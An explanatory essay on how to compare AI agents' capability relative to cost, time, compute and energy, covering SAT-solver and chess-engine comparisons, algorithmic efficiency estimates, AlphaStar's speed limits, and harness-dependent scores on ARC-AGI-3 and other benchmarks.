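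METR thinks it has probably underestimated the human cost. One contributor it interviewed estimated that he spent about 500 hours over the year on background thinking and discussion, which METR's estimate leaves out. Spread over his 18 records, that is about 28 hours each, more than the average of 24 hours that the two contributors reported for working on a record directly. Including such time could double the human cost and make the agents look considerably better.

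Another weakness is that METR ran each model only once. Repeating the measurements shows whether an improvement is real, but not whether the agent was lucky to find it. The difference between $2,300 and $3,300 is therefore weak evidence that Opus 4.8 is the better optimiser. The finding that these agents contributed little on their own is more convincing, since it holds for all six models, but it may already be out of date. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that the test left out Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, and METR thinks a better harness would have cut the costs. The test also doesn't measure how much agents help the people they work with.

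### What curves cost, and where human comparisons end

METR could afford only a few runs of this size. The main experiment by McFadyen and colleagues needed almost 24,000 runs, each with a limit of 5 to 30 million tokens. AISI reports that a recent model used up to a billion tokens on a task in another test, where models have to rebuild existing software from scratch.

AISI is trying to predict results at high budgets from cheaper runs, but this is risky if a curve changes slope. The human in the example gains 10 points between $1 and $10, and extending that trend would predict a score of 20% at $100 instead of the actual 50%. AISI is also developing a more modest approach, which finds the budget at which a model stops solving harder tasks. Testers could then save the expensive runs for models that are still improving.

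Comparisons with people can also fail once agents outscore them at every budget. Suppose an agent C scores 20%, 60%, 80% and 95% at the four budgets in the example. The human never catches up, so C has no finite expenditure horizon, and neither would an even better agent. Human-equivalent spending can still be calculated at $10, where matching C's 60% would take about $178 of human work, but not at $1,000, because no tested amount of human work reaches 95%.

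We can still compare how much the human and C each spend to reach the same score. The human needs $100 to score 50% and C needs about $5.60, so C is about 18 times cheaper. A later agent that needed only 56 cents would be about 180 times cheaper, so this ratio can still show progress after the expenditure horizon no longer works. But it measures progress only on work that people can already do, so it wouldn't distinguish between two agents that differ only in what they can achieve beyond that.

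## Which resource should be held equal

The horizontal axis of a score curve can show dollars, tokens, operations, minutes or energy, and changing the axis can change which of two agents looks better. Researchers disagree about which resources a measure of capability should adjust for. Some would adjust for all of them, as Yudkowsky tried to do when he divided achievement by resources. Others would adjust only for hardware, so that a faster chip doesn't change the score but a program that needs fewer operations scores higher. Others would adjust for nothing, because an agent's effects on the world depend on what its owner can afford to run.

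Suppose cheaper chips let criminals run a hacking agent ten times as long for the same money, and the agent now breaks into systems that had resisted it. An engineer comparing program designs learns nothing from this, since the code is the same. But the owners of those systems face a bigger threat, and it doesn't matter to them whether better code or cheaper chips caused it. The disagreement is therefore largely about what the measure is for. People who agree on the purpose still have to choose a unit, and every available unit reflects something besides the program.

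### Two agents in five units

Suppose two agents each solve 60% of the tasks in a benchmark. One uses a model with 10 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and needs 1 million tokens per task. The other uses a model with 100 billion parameters and needs 200,000 tokens per task. *Divergent Paths* (2026), a study of agents' step-by-step records, estimates computation using the rule that a model performs about 2 operations per parameter for each token it processes. The table applies this rule and adds invented speeds, prices and energy figures.

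| Per task | Small agent | Large agent | Uses less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 1 million | 200,000 | Large |
| Operations | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 4 × 10¹⁶ | Small |
| Time | 167 minutes (100 tokens a second) | 67 minutes (50 tokens a second) | Large |
| Money | $1 ($1 per million tokens) | $2 ($10 per million tokens) | Small |
| Energy | 200 watt-hours | 300 watt-hours | Small |

If a tester stops every run at 200,000 tokens, the large agent scores 60% and the small one scores less. Stopping every run at 2 × 10¹⁶ operations instead reverses the order, with the small agent scoring 60%.

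Tokens are easy to count, but the count doesn't reflect the size of the model, and it depends on how the model splits up text. If one model writes a page as 600 tokens and another writes the same page as 800, the second seems to use a third more. Agents also reread their history at every step, and providers charge less for text they have cached from an earlier request. *TraceBench* (2026) therefore calculates the dollar cost of a run using separate prices per million tokens for new text the model reads, cached text it reads, and text it writes.

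Suppose a run reads 1 million tokens, 900,000 of them from the cache, and writes 20,000. If a million tokens cost $2 to read fresh, $0.20 to read from the cache and $10 to write, the run costs $0.58. Without the cache, the same number of tokens would cost $2.20.

Counting operations comes closest to describing the program alone, but outsiders often can't do it because many companies don't publish the size of their models. *AgentGrad* (2026), which compares methods of improving agents' prompts, could report only tokens, time and cost for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, and needed an open model to report operations. Operations also differ in the resources they use. Multiplying two 4-bit numbers takes less circuitry and energy than multiplying two 16-bit numbers. A count also leaves out the time chips spend waiting for data from memory, which is often much of the total. Some improvements in software therefore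 don't show up in the count. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, mention FlashAttention, a way of organising a model's calculations that saves time and energy without changing the number of operations.

The time an agent takes depends heavily on who runs the model. In *PAST-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for personal assistants, two models used almost the same number of tokens per episode in the same harness, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro took 135 seconds and MiniMax-M2.7 took 71. *cua-speedrun* (2026), which measures how quickly agents operate a computer, tries to correct for this by keeping the time each agent spent waiting for the computer and assuming that every model writes 100 tokens a second. Astra's adjusted time is then shorter than Opus's, because Astra writes 1,579 tokens per task and Opus writes 1,795. The correction removes differences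 between providers, but it also removes a real difference between models, since a larger model usually takes longer to produce a token on the same chips.

Measuring resources in money allows unlike things, such as tokens, rented chips and human labour, to be added up. But prices include profit margins, and sellers can change them at any time. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) describes a model that had three prices on its release: a discounted launch price from its developer, the developer's price as an aggregator recorded it, and the prices of resellers. In the example above, if the large model's seller cut the price from $10 to $4 per million tokens, the large agent would cost $0.80 per task and become the cheaper one, with no change to either program.

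Discounts don't affect how much energy a run uses, but the amount depends on the chips as well as the program. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) cites measurements of 0.0001 to 0.002 watt-hours per written token, depending on the size of the model. Measuring energy also leaves out the cost of the chips, so an agent that needs a roomful of very efficient and very expensive processors could appear to need few resources.

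### What the developer paid in advance

An agent may need little compute to run because its developer used a lot to train it. *Divergent Paths* counts about 6 operations per parameter for each token in training, three times as many as in running the model. Suppose the small model was trained on 40 trillion tokens and the large one on 2 trillion. Training the small model then took 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations, twice the 1.2 × 10²⁴ for the large one.

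The small agent uses 2 × 10¹⁶ fewer operations per task, so it takes 60 million tasks to make up for its additional training. To minimise total operations, a company that expects to run a billion tasks should choose the small agent, while a laboratory that trains a model for a single project should choose the large one. Anyone who includes training in a comparison therefore has to state how many tasks the agent will perform.

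It is also unclear where training begins. Developers often train a small model on the answers of a larger one, and they run many experiments before the final training run. Leaving out the larger model's training makes the small model look more efficient than the whole process was. But several models may share the same earlier work, so counting all of it requires a decision about how to divide it among them.

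A tester who ignores running costs can make the opposite mistake. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) summarises the philosopher Toby Ord's argument that more reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, mainly teaches models to make good use of longer outputs, which users must then pay for to get the benefit. Ord estimates that developers would need about 10,000 times more of this training to match the gain from 100 times more run-time compute. Epoch AI replies that there is little data on this kind of training and that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly. If Ord is right, it makes little sense to credit the gain to training or run-time spending alone, because each is worth much less without the other.

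### When speed counts

A calculator with a chip a thousand times faster gives the same answers sooner, but we wouldn't call it more intelligent. This is the best intuitive argument for excluding hardware speed from a measure of capability, but it depends on the calculator having no deadline and doing the same calculation on either chip.

A self-driving car at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 28 metres while its program takes two seconds to recognise a pedestrian. With the same program on chips ten times faster, it covers less than 3 metres, which makes the car much safer. A test of driving therefore has to run in real time on the hardware that the car will carry. The same applies to an agent that defends a network during an attack. A two-second delay is irrelevant for an agent writing a report due next week.

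Speed can matter even without a strict deadline if each step depends on the result of the previous one. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, points out that a single figure for compute doesn't distinguish serial work, which must happen in order, from parallel work. A thousand slow machines can try a thousand passwords as quickly as one machine that is a thousand times faster. But if an agent needs each test result to choose its next fix, the thousand machines may be hardly faster than a single slow one.

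### Old programs on new machines

One way to separate the effects of software and hardware is to hold one fixed and change the other. Chess programs and other classic algorithms suit this approach because they have clear results and can often run on machines from different periods. In a 2013 study cited in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Katja Grace examined progress in six fields, including chess and Go. She estimated that better algorithms had contributed 50% to 100% as much as better hardware. For example, if faster machines added 400 rating points in chess, better algorithms would have added 200 to 400.

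Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, tested the two factors directly. A SAT solver looks for a way to set true-or-false variables that makes a logical formula true, which is useful for tasks such as checking chip designs. Fichte and colleagues ran three old solvers and three modern ones on a 1999 computer and a 2019 computer. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems.

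| Solver | Solved on the 1999 computer | Solved on the 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat (2019) | 77 | 195 |

Old solvers on the old computer solved 53 problems on average. New hardware alone raised the average by 27, to 80, and new software alone raised it by 41, to 94. Fichte and colleagues conclude that software contributed at least as much as hardware. But the table also shows that the two depend closely on each other. If the gains were independent, they would add up to 68 problems. Together they add 138, so about half of the progress came from the combination.

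The computer even affects which solver is best. Grasp solved almost twice as many problems as siege on the old computer but fewer than siege on the new one. MapleSat did best on the new computer but worst of the three modern solvers on the old one. Fichte and colleagues explain that programmers design solvers to exploit new hardware and chip designers respond to the demands of new algorithms. A modern solver may therefore be efficient only on the kind of machine it was written for.

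The problems probably favoured the modern solvers somewhat, because researchers have often used this set to tune their solvers. The programmers of the old solvers could not have done so, since the problems came from competitions in 2009 and 2012. On the other hand, the experiment left out modern solvers that use many processors at once, because the old computer couldn't run them properly. Fichte and colleagues warn that the result might differ for other solvers or other problems.

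### No single multiplier for software

A leading language model would not fit on a computer from 1999, so researchers compare methods by algorithmic efficiency, which is how much compute a method needs to reach a fixed level of performance. For image recognition, the training compute needed to match AlexNet, a well-known 2012 model, fell by a factor of 44 by 2019, or about 1.7 times a year. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) notes that algorithmic gains and hardware gains multiply. If a chip performs ten times as many operations per dollar and a new method needs a tenth of the operations, the cost of reaching the same performance falls by a factor of 100.

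For language models, a 2024 study by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and others estimated a 22,000-fold gain from better algorithms between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5 times a year on average. Whitfill (2025) argues that the true total may be about ten times lower, because the newer models also had more compute and the estimate may include some of the effect of that compute.

Gundlach and colleagues looked for the source of the gain by training small models with and without individual improvements. Most improvements saved less than half of the compute. The improvements also overlapped. Their separate effects multiplied to a gain of 21.7 times over an older design, but a model with all of them was only 7.9 times as efficient. Even with published estimates for improvements they could not test, such as better training data, the total gain stayed below 100 times.

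The missing gains seem to appear only at larger scales. Before 2017, many language models used a design called the LSTM, and today nearly all use the transformer. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that at the scale of 2023 models, the switch from LSTMs to early transformers cut the compute needed by a factor of 352. Better balancing of model size against the amount of training data, which also matters more in large models, cut it by another factor of 3.7. With all other improvements, the total reduction comes to a factor of 3,360, or about 2.1 per year.

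The qualitative finding is more certain than the figure of 3,360. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the extrapolation extends to runs with 1.3 × 10²² operations, far beyond the experiments, so a small error in the measured trend would greatly change that figure. LSTMs might do better at large scales if researchers tuned them as carefully as transformers. But when Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two trends by 25% in either direction, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the reconstructed gains on a logarithmic scale.

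If efficiency gains depend on scale, a figure such as "ten times more efficient" describes an agent's software only at a particular scale. When score is plotted against a resource on a logarithmic axis, a fixed multiplier would shift the whole curve sideways, while a gain that grows with scale would also change the curve's slope.

The rate of progress then also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever-larger transformers with an improvement called mixture of experts, which activates only part of the model for each token. The efficiency of these models grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but doesn't grow relative to ordinary transformers, because they are always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers.

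*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that a single multiplier is the wrong model, but offers another explanation for the pattern. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large scales because companies were building ever-larger models. If compute stopped growing, researchers might look for improvements at the existing scale instead, but the past data can't show how many they would find.

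*GATE* still uses "effective compute", meaning actual compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, though it states that this measure ignores scale and treats reducing the compute needed for an existing ability the same as creating a new one. The measure seems reasonable for a rough economic forecast, but not for deciding which of two agents has better software.

### The price of a fixed score

Those studies are about training, and the best evidence on efficiency at run time comes from prices. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) combined the number of tokens that models used on three benchmarks with archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025. Among models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price, the price of a given score fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and 11.7 on competition mathematics.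 SWE-bench Verified had only 13 data points, and its 90% interval of 0.7 to 32 includes the possibility that the price didn't fall.

To isolate the effect of better algorithms, they looked separately at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Competition should keep the price of these models close to the cost of computing, so a fall in price should come from cheaper hardware and better algorithms. Dividing that fall by the fall in hardware prices leaves the part due to algorithms.

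| Cause of the yearly fall in price | GPQA Diamond | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Competition and margins | 1.15 times | 2.49 times |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.43 times | 1.43 times |
| Better algorithms | 3.22 times | 3.28 times |
| **All three multiplied** | **5.3 times** | **11.7 times** |

Both estimates are about 3 times a year, but their 90% intervals are wide (1.5 to 6.8 and 1.4 to 7.9), so their agreement is weak evidence. The agreement also depends on selecting the models with the best value. Among all open-weight models, the estimate for GPQA Diamond is 0.85 after the adjustment for hardware, which means no gain. The selection makes sense for a buyer who always picks the best offer, but the result is a poor guide to a typical new model. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) still gives the 3.22 figure half the total weight when it combines four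 measures of efficiency.

Over the same period, the cost of running the best available model on these benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. Gundlach and colleagues explain how both trends can occur together. If computing becomes ten times cheaper but a slightly better score requires a hundred times as much of it, a record score costs ten times as much as before. When they held the cost of the test fixed, scores on GPQA Diamond improved about half as fast. Rising costs made much less difference on the other two benchmarks.

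In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that the price of achieving a fixed score had fallen even faster, by a factor of 13 a year since 2023. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* gives an example from the report. An OpenAI model released in January 2025 answered about 81% of GPQA Diamond questions correctly for $0.30 each, and less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 each. According to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, prices fall by about 66% a quarter when a level of performance is new and by 32% two years later. The decline may slow because the first company to reach a new level can charge extra until competitors catch up, though Epoch AI did not test this explanation. Part of the fall would then come from shrinking profits rather than better programs. Developers may also have optimised their models for these tests.

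Zhu's index covers the whole market instead of following the cheapest model at each level. It relates the list prices of text and code models to their estimated ability. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token at constant quality fell by about 40% a year, or a factor of 1.7. An index that tracked only price changes on existing models would have fallen by about 7% a year, because most of the gain came from new models that offered more ability for a similar price.

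Zhu also shows how much the estimated rate of price decline depends on the scale of ability. Leaving out six benchmarks that may have leaked into training data hardly changes the order of the models (a rank correlation of 0.998), but it slows the estimated decline to about 30% a year. As with Anthropic's index of its own progress, the result depends on the gaps between models' scores as well as their order.

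A price per token can also mislead a buyer. If a new model costs half as much per token but uses three times as many tokens, each task costs 50% more. The first version of Zhu's paper, from August 2026, included a result for the price per completed task, but he withdrew that result in November. The token counts came from a single measurement that summer, and he had applied them to all earlier months. The revised estimates of the yearly change in the logarithm of the price range from -0.58 to +0.79, depending on the method, and every interval includes zero. So Zhu's data can't show whether the price of a completed task rose or fell.

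### Matching the unit to the decision

Knowing who will use the result and which resource limits them makes it easier to choose which resource to hold equal. A researcher who wants to know which program is better designed should hold operations equal, at the same numerical precision, and compare the programs at several scales. If the programs learned in different ways, the comparison should also include training compute. A forecaster needs separate trends for operations and for the price of hardware, since one could slow down without the other.

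A company that wants to buy an agent should compare agents by what it would cost to get an acceptable result within its deadline, at current prices and including the cost of checking. Redwood Research adapted METR's time horizon for this purpose. Its version estimates the longest task that an agent has a better than even chance of completing for no more than a set fraction of what a human would cost, with fractions from 1/4 to 1/32. It models the chance of success separately from the chance that a success falls within the cost limit, because agents are less likely to complete longer tasks, but when they do, the cost is more likely to be low relative to a human's.

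Someone assessing the danger from an attacker should account for all the money, time and hardware the attacker could plausibly obtain. If chips become cheaper, the assessment has to change even if the agent stays the same.

Sometimes the choice of unit makes no difference, because one agent reaches the same score with less of every resource. If the ranking of the agents depends on the unit, testers can report the point at which the ranking changes. In the example with two agents, the small one is cheaper as long as the large model costs more than $5 per million tokens, and a buyer can compare that threshold with the current price.

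## How to compare agents that are built differently

Comparing two agents on the same budget can still be unfair, because a setup that suits one may hold back the other. Some testers run every model in the same harness so that differences in score come from the models, but this can handicap a model trained to work differently. Others run each model in the harness in which it performs best, because that is how people will use it, but then a better score may be due to the engineers who built the harness. Computer chess had both problems in 2017.

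### AlphaZero against Stockfish

In December 2017, Google's AI company DeepMind announced that AlphaZero, a program that had learned chess only by playing against itself, had beaten Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. Stockfish examined tens of millions of positions a second on ordinary processors and judged each with a quick formula that people had written and tuned. AlphaZero examined about a thousandth as many and judged each with a large neural network that ran on TPUs, Google's own AI chips.

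Silver, Hubert and colleagues described this match in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) and a second match in *A General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm That Masters Chess, Shogi, and Go through Self-Play* (2018).

| | 2017 match | 2018 match |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
| Thinking time | 1 minute per move | 3 hours per game, plus 15 seconds per move |
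| AlphaZero's main hardware | 4 TPUs | 4 TPUs |
| Stockfish's hardware | 64 processor threads | 44 processor cores |
| Stockfish's memory for analysed positions | 1 GB | 32 GB |
| Positions per second, AlphaZero | 80,000 | 60,000 |
| Positions per second, Stockfish | 70 million | 60 million |

Tord Romstad, an original Stockfish developer, called the first match a comparison of "apples to orangutans". He objected that Stockfish was a year-old version with far too little memory for so many threads, and that AlphaZero ran on chips nobody could buy. He also objected to the fixed minute per move. Stockfish's programmers had put a lot of work into making it identify critical moments and spend more time on them. The fixed minute made that work useless, so the rule put Stockfish at a greater disadvantage even though it applied to both programs.

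The second match corrected the time control and memory settings. AlphaZero's share of the points fell from 64% to about 57%, which reduced its lead in chess rating points from about 100 to about 50. The unfair settings may have caused part of the original lead, but several conditions changed at once, and longer thinking times tend to produce more draws. The complaints about the settings were reasonable, but AlphaZero still won the second match, as well as further matches against a newer version of Stockfish and a version with a library of prepared openings.

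The hardware was harder to make equal. AlphaZero examined about a thousandth as many positions as Stockfish, but it did far more computation on each one. At full speed, its four TPUs could perform up to about 6 billion simple operations per position, while Stockfish's processors spent about 1,600 clock cycles on each. There is no exact way to convert TPU operations into clock cycles on an ordinary processor.

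AlphaZero also beat Stockfish when DeepMind gave it only a tenth of Stockfish's time, and Stockfish outscored it only with about 30 times as much time. These results are more informative than another match under supposedly equal conditions, because readers can apply their own idea of fairness. Someone who thinks AlphaZero's machine was five times as powerful as Stockfish's can conclude that AlphaZero would probably still have won on equal hardware, if extra hardware helps about as much as extra time.

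Chess tournaments have dealt with unequal hardware in different ways. Since 2010, the International Computer Games Association has awarded one title for programs on any hardware and another for programs on identical machines. In 2018, Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, entered the Top Chess Engine Championship, an online contest. To accommodate it, the organisers added a machine with graphics chips for neural-network programs and kept a machine with ordinary processors for the rest. In the championship's final, both programs play each chosen opening from both sides, so neither benefits from an opening that favours one side.

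The organisers' choice of machines still affects the result. In 2019, Stockfish won one final by 50.5 to 49.5 and Leela won the next by 53.5 to 46.5. With margins that small, a different graphics card might well have changed the winner. Chess enthusiasts therefore devised the "Leela ratio", which compares the two programs' search speeds and equals 1 when those speeds are in the same proportion as in DeepMind's first match. People can use it to tell when a machine favours one side more than DeepMind's did, but it doesn't show that DeepMind's proportion was fair.

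### AlphaStar's limits on speed

DeepMind had a related problem with AlphaStar, its agent for StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players command armies in real time. A computer can issue commands much faster than a person, so it could win battles without good strategy. AlphaStar beat two professional players 10–0 in matches that DeepMind announced in January 2019. It averaged about 280 actions a minute, fewer than either professional, and DeepMind presented this as evidence that AlphaStar had not won through speed.

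Critics replied that the average hid short bursts of very fast and precise control in the decisive battles. DeepMind's limits did allow bursts of up to 50 actions in any 5 seconds, a rate of 600 a minute, as long as AlphaStar slowed down afterwards. AlphaStar could also see all the visible parts of the map at once, while a human has to move a camera to see them. A version that had to use the camera lost its only public game, though one game is weak evidence of how much the camera mattered.

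*Grandmaster Level in StarCraft II Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes a new version of AlphaStar that used the camera view and was limited to 22 actions in any 5 seconds. It ranked above 99.8% of active players on the official game server. This result is better evidence of strategic skill than the 10–0 victory, because the new version was allowed less than half as many actions in a burst. But no limit makes an agent's physical control exactly match a human's. To find out how much of AlphaStar's success came from speed, researchers would have to measure its win rate under several limits, which would give a curve like the ones for spending.

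### Two harnesses for ARC-AGI-3

The dispute over GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3, 62.7% and 99.9%, is also about an interface. A model that reasons before it acts writes both private reasoning and a reply that the harness acts on. OpenAI found two reasons why GPT-5.6 Sol had done so badly in ARC Prize's official harness. The harness discarded the private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work the game out again from a record of its moves and some brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the history once it exceeded 175,000 characters.

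ARC Prize's Standard harness discards a model's private reasoning after each move, so it tests how well the model takes notes as well as how well it learns. Suppose an agent learns that a door opens only while a block rests on a switch. It can use this rule for the rest of the game if it writes it in its notes, but otherwise it loses the rule one move later. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the private reasoning and condenses a long history instead of cutting it off.

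ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort in both harnesses. The table shows four of them.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With reasoning switched off, Astra scored 34 points more in the Provider Adapter harness than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. Reasoning effort changed the score by up to 45 points in the Standard harness and by about 3 in the Provider Adapter harness. Someone testing whether reasoning helps would therefore have reached opposite conclusions in the two harnesses. ARC Prize's policy is to run each setting once, so smaller differences, such as 98.6% versus 99.9%, could be chance.

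ARC Prize says the Standard harness compares models from different companies using the same minimal interface. The foundation believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The Provider Adapter harness measures how well a model does with the memory features its own developer designed. When it launched the benchmark, ARC Prize kept all custom harnesses off the official leaderboard because, according to The Decoder, it wanted to measure the model's intelligence and not that of the people who had built a system for the task. It now reports both results for a model and labels them.

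OpenAI argues that a test should use the same settings as real products. It trains its models to keep their reasoning during a task, and ChatGPT keeps it too. On this view, the Standard harness tests Astra under conditions it wasn't designed for, much as the fixed minute did with Stockfish. OpenAI's launch announcement for Astra therefore presents the 99.9% as the result and says the model has reached the benchmark's ceiling.

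ARC Prize's worry about human help applies strongly to a harness that helps with only some games, as the one from Duke University did. It applies much less to the Provider Adapter, which contains nothing about the games and would work the same way for a legal question. The 99.9% figure is therefore good evidence that Astra itself can work out these games if it is allowed to remember its reasoning. The 62.7% figure is the right one for comparing Astra with a model tested only in the Standard harness.

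The neutrality of the Standard harness is also disputed. The Decoder describes a disagreement over whether ARC Prize connected to OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked features Claude's interface already had. If it did, the same harness gave different companies' models different amounts of memory, and part of Sol's deficit came from the older interface.

ARC Prize also tried Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let it run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict where the patrols would go, and another to check its predictions. ARC Prize treats such results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because its human testers had neither a code interpreter nor scratch paper. But Astra wrote the tools itself, so they are partly evidence of its own skill. Karten's *Continual Harness* goes further,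 with a harness in which the model saves memories, writes reusable skills, starts helper agents and rewrites its own instructions while it plays. A tester who fixes this kind of harness at the start of a run does not know what it will contain at the end.

### When the ranking flips

In this invented example, a harness adds more points to some models than to others, so the choice of harness matters when comparing models.

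| | Harness 1 | Harness 2 | Gain from harness 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 60% | 65% | 5 points |
| Model Q | 45% | 80% | 35 points |
| **Better model** | **P, by 15 points** | **Q, by 15 points** | |

Statisticians call this an interaction. If harness 2 had added 5 points to Q, as it did to P, Q would have scored 50%. The other 30 points come from combining Q with harness 2. Nobody can assign them to the model or the harness alone, just as Fichte and colleagues could not assign half the progress in SAT solving to hardware or software. Averaging each model's scores would make the two look equally good, at 62.5%, even though their scores differ under both harnesses.

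A claim such as "Q is the better model" is then incomplete. A company that already uses harness 1 and can't replace it should choose P, while a company that can choose both the model and the harness should choose Q with harness 2. The claim would be true without qualification only if Q did better in every harness anyone might reasonably use.

The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* is one of the largest attempts to vary the model, the harness and the benchmark together. It covers 21,730 runs of 9 models on 9 benchmarks of coding, web navigation, science and customer service, which cost about $40,000. More reasoning effort lowered accuracy in most of its comparisons, so a tester can't assume that the highest setting shows a model at its best.

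CORE-Bench asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers from the published code. In December 2025, the leaderboard's organisers reported that the ranking of two models on it reversed when the harness changed. In the leaderboard's own harness, the older Claude Opus 4.1 solved 51% of the tasks and the newer Claude Opus 4.5 solved 42%. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, Opus 4.1 solved 42% and Opus 4.5 solved 78%. The benchmark has only 45 tasks, so the older model's 9-point lead amounts to four tasks and could be luck. The newer model's lead of 16 tasks in Claude Code is too large to be luck. So the change of harness clearly affected the two models differently, even though Opus 4.1 may not be better in the leaderboard's harness.

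People often claim that a new harness has reversed the ranking of two models when they don't have scores for both models in both harnesses. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 led ARC-AGI-3 with 30.2%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), while Sol scored 7.8%. OpenAI then claimed that Sol beat Opus 5 in a harness that let it keep its reasoning and condense its history. But OpenAI's 38.3% for Sol comes from the public games, and Opus 5's 30.2% comes from hidden ones. To settle the matter, someone would have to run both models in both harnesses on the same games.

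A better harness can also eliminate the gap between two models' scores. Strands Agents, which develops an open-source harness, reports that Opus 5 scored 99.95% with it, and TNW reports that Opus 5 cleared every level with a harness built by Nvidia. If these claims hold up on hidden games, Opus 5 and Astra both score nearly 100% in a favourable harness. Astra's lead of more than 30 points in the Standard harness would then reflect how well each model performs with a poor memory, and the games would be too easy to show any other difference between them.

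### Harness gains as training compute

*AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposed a common unit for improvements such as prompts, tools and harnesses. An improvement's compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which training compute would have to increase to raise the score by the same amount.

Suppose three models of the same design, trained with 1, 10 and 100 units of compute, score 40%, 50% and 60%. A new harness raises the middle model's score to 57%. Each tenfold increase in training compute adds 10 points, so the harness's 7-point gain equals the gain from about 5 times as much training compute ($10^{0.7}$). Davidson and colleagues surveyed the techniques of the time and found that, on the benchmarks they examined, most improved performance by more than a 5-fold increase in training compute would, and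 some by more than a 20-fold increase would.

The unit is useful to regulators who rely on training compute, because it shows how much a cheap addition can improve a model that is below a legal threshold. But the figure applies only to a particular combination of model, harness and benchmark. If the same harness raises the smallest model's score only from 40% to 41%, it is worth just 1.3 times the training compute for that model. If it raises the largest model's score to 75%, the gain can only be extrapolated, because no model in the series scores that high without the harness.

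Watson's *Beyond Compute* proposes a capability score for regulators that adds up 13 factors, giving scaffolding and tool use a weight of 4%. A better harness would therefore add the same amount to every model's score. The tests of harnesses suggest this is wrong, since the same change can help one model a great deal and another almost not at all.

### Many copies as one agent

Copies of a model that work on a task together count as one agent. The agent is everything between the task and the final answer, and its expenditure is the total for all the copies. Chess programs are treated the same way. AlphaZero ran on four chips and Stockfish on 64 threads, and each counted as one player. METR likewise treats running several attempts and keeping the best as a strategy of the harness.

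Suppose one copy of an agent costs $10, takes an hour and solves a task 20% of the time. If ten copies work independently, at least one succeeds 89% of the time ($1 - 0.8^{10}$), provided that their failures are unrelated and that something can recognise the correct answer. If money is the limit, the fair comparison is with a single agent that also has $100 to spend. If time is the limit, it is with a single agent that also has an hour. The group might win under the time limit and lose under the money limit, because a single agent with $100 can learn from its early mistakes.

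A group can also shift resources between tasks. If a test allows $1,000 for 100 tasks and half of them cost only $2 each, $18 is left for each of the others. A cap of $10 per task would prevent this. METR points out that letting an agent distribute an average budget as it likes is a different test from giving it a fixed budget for every task, so testers have to state which one they used.

Someone deciding how many copies of an agent to run needs to know how much each additional copy contributes. The group's total score doesn't show this, but a tester can measure it by running groups of different sizes. A tester can also treat a person and the agents they work with as one system, as long as the person's hours are included in the cost.

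### When the tester is the weak link

Poor elicitation can make a capable agent look weak, and the tester may not notice. OpenAI writes that it traced Sol's low score on a public benchmark to a generic harness that discarded the model's reasoning, and that this was not the first such case. The company could find the fault because it knows how it trains its models, but an outside tester might have concluded that Sol was bad at puzzle games.

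Unequal effort is a particular danger when the people running a comparison built one of the agents. They know how to get the best out of their own agent and often run its rivals with default settings. DeepMind's choice of memory for Stockfish in 2017 is an example, whether or not anyone intended it. One remedy is to let each agent's developers configure it, with the same limits on time and money.

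But the more setups someone tries, the more luck tends to raise the best score. If ten harnesses are equally good and each measured score has a typical random error of 3 points, the highest of the ten will be about 4.6 points too high on average. TNW reports that Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy use "benchmaxxing" to mean rerunning evaluations under different conditions until the score improves. Testers can avoid this bias by choosing the harness on one set of tasks and measuring its score on another, as METR does for its time horizons.

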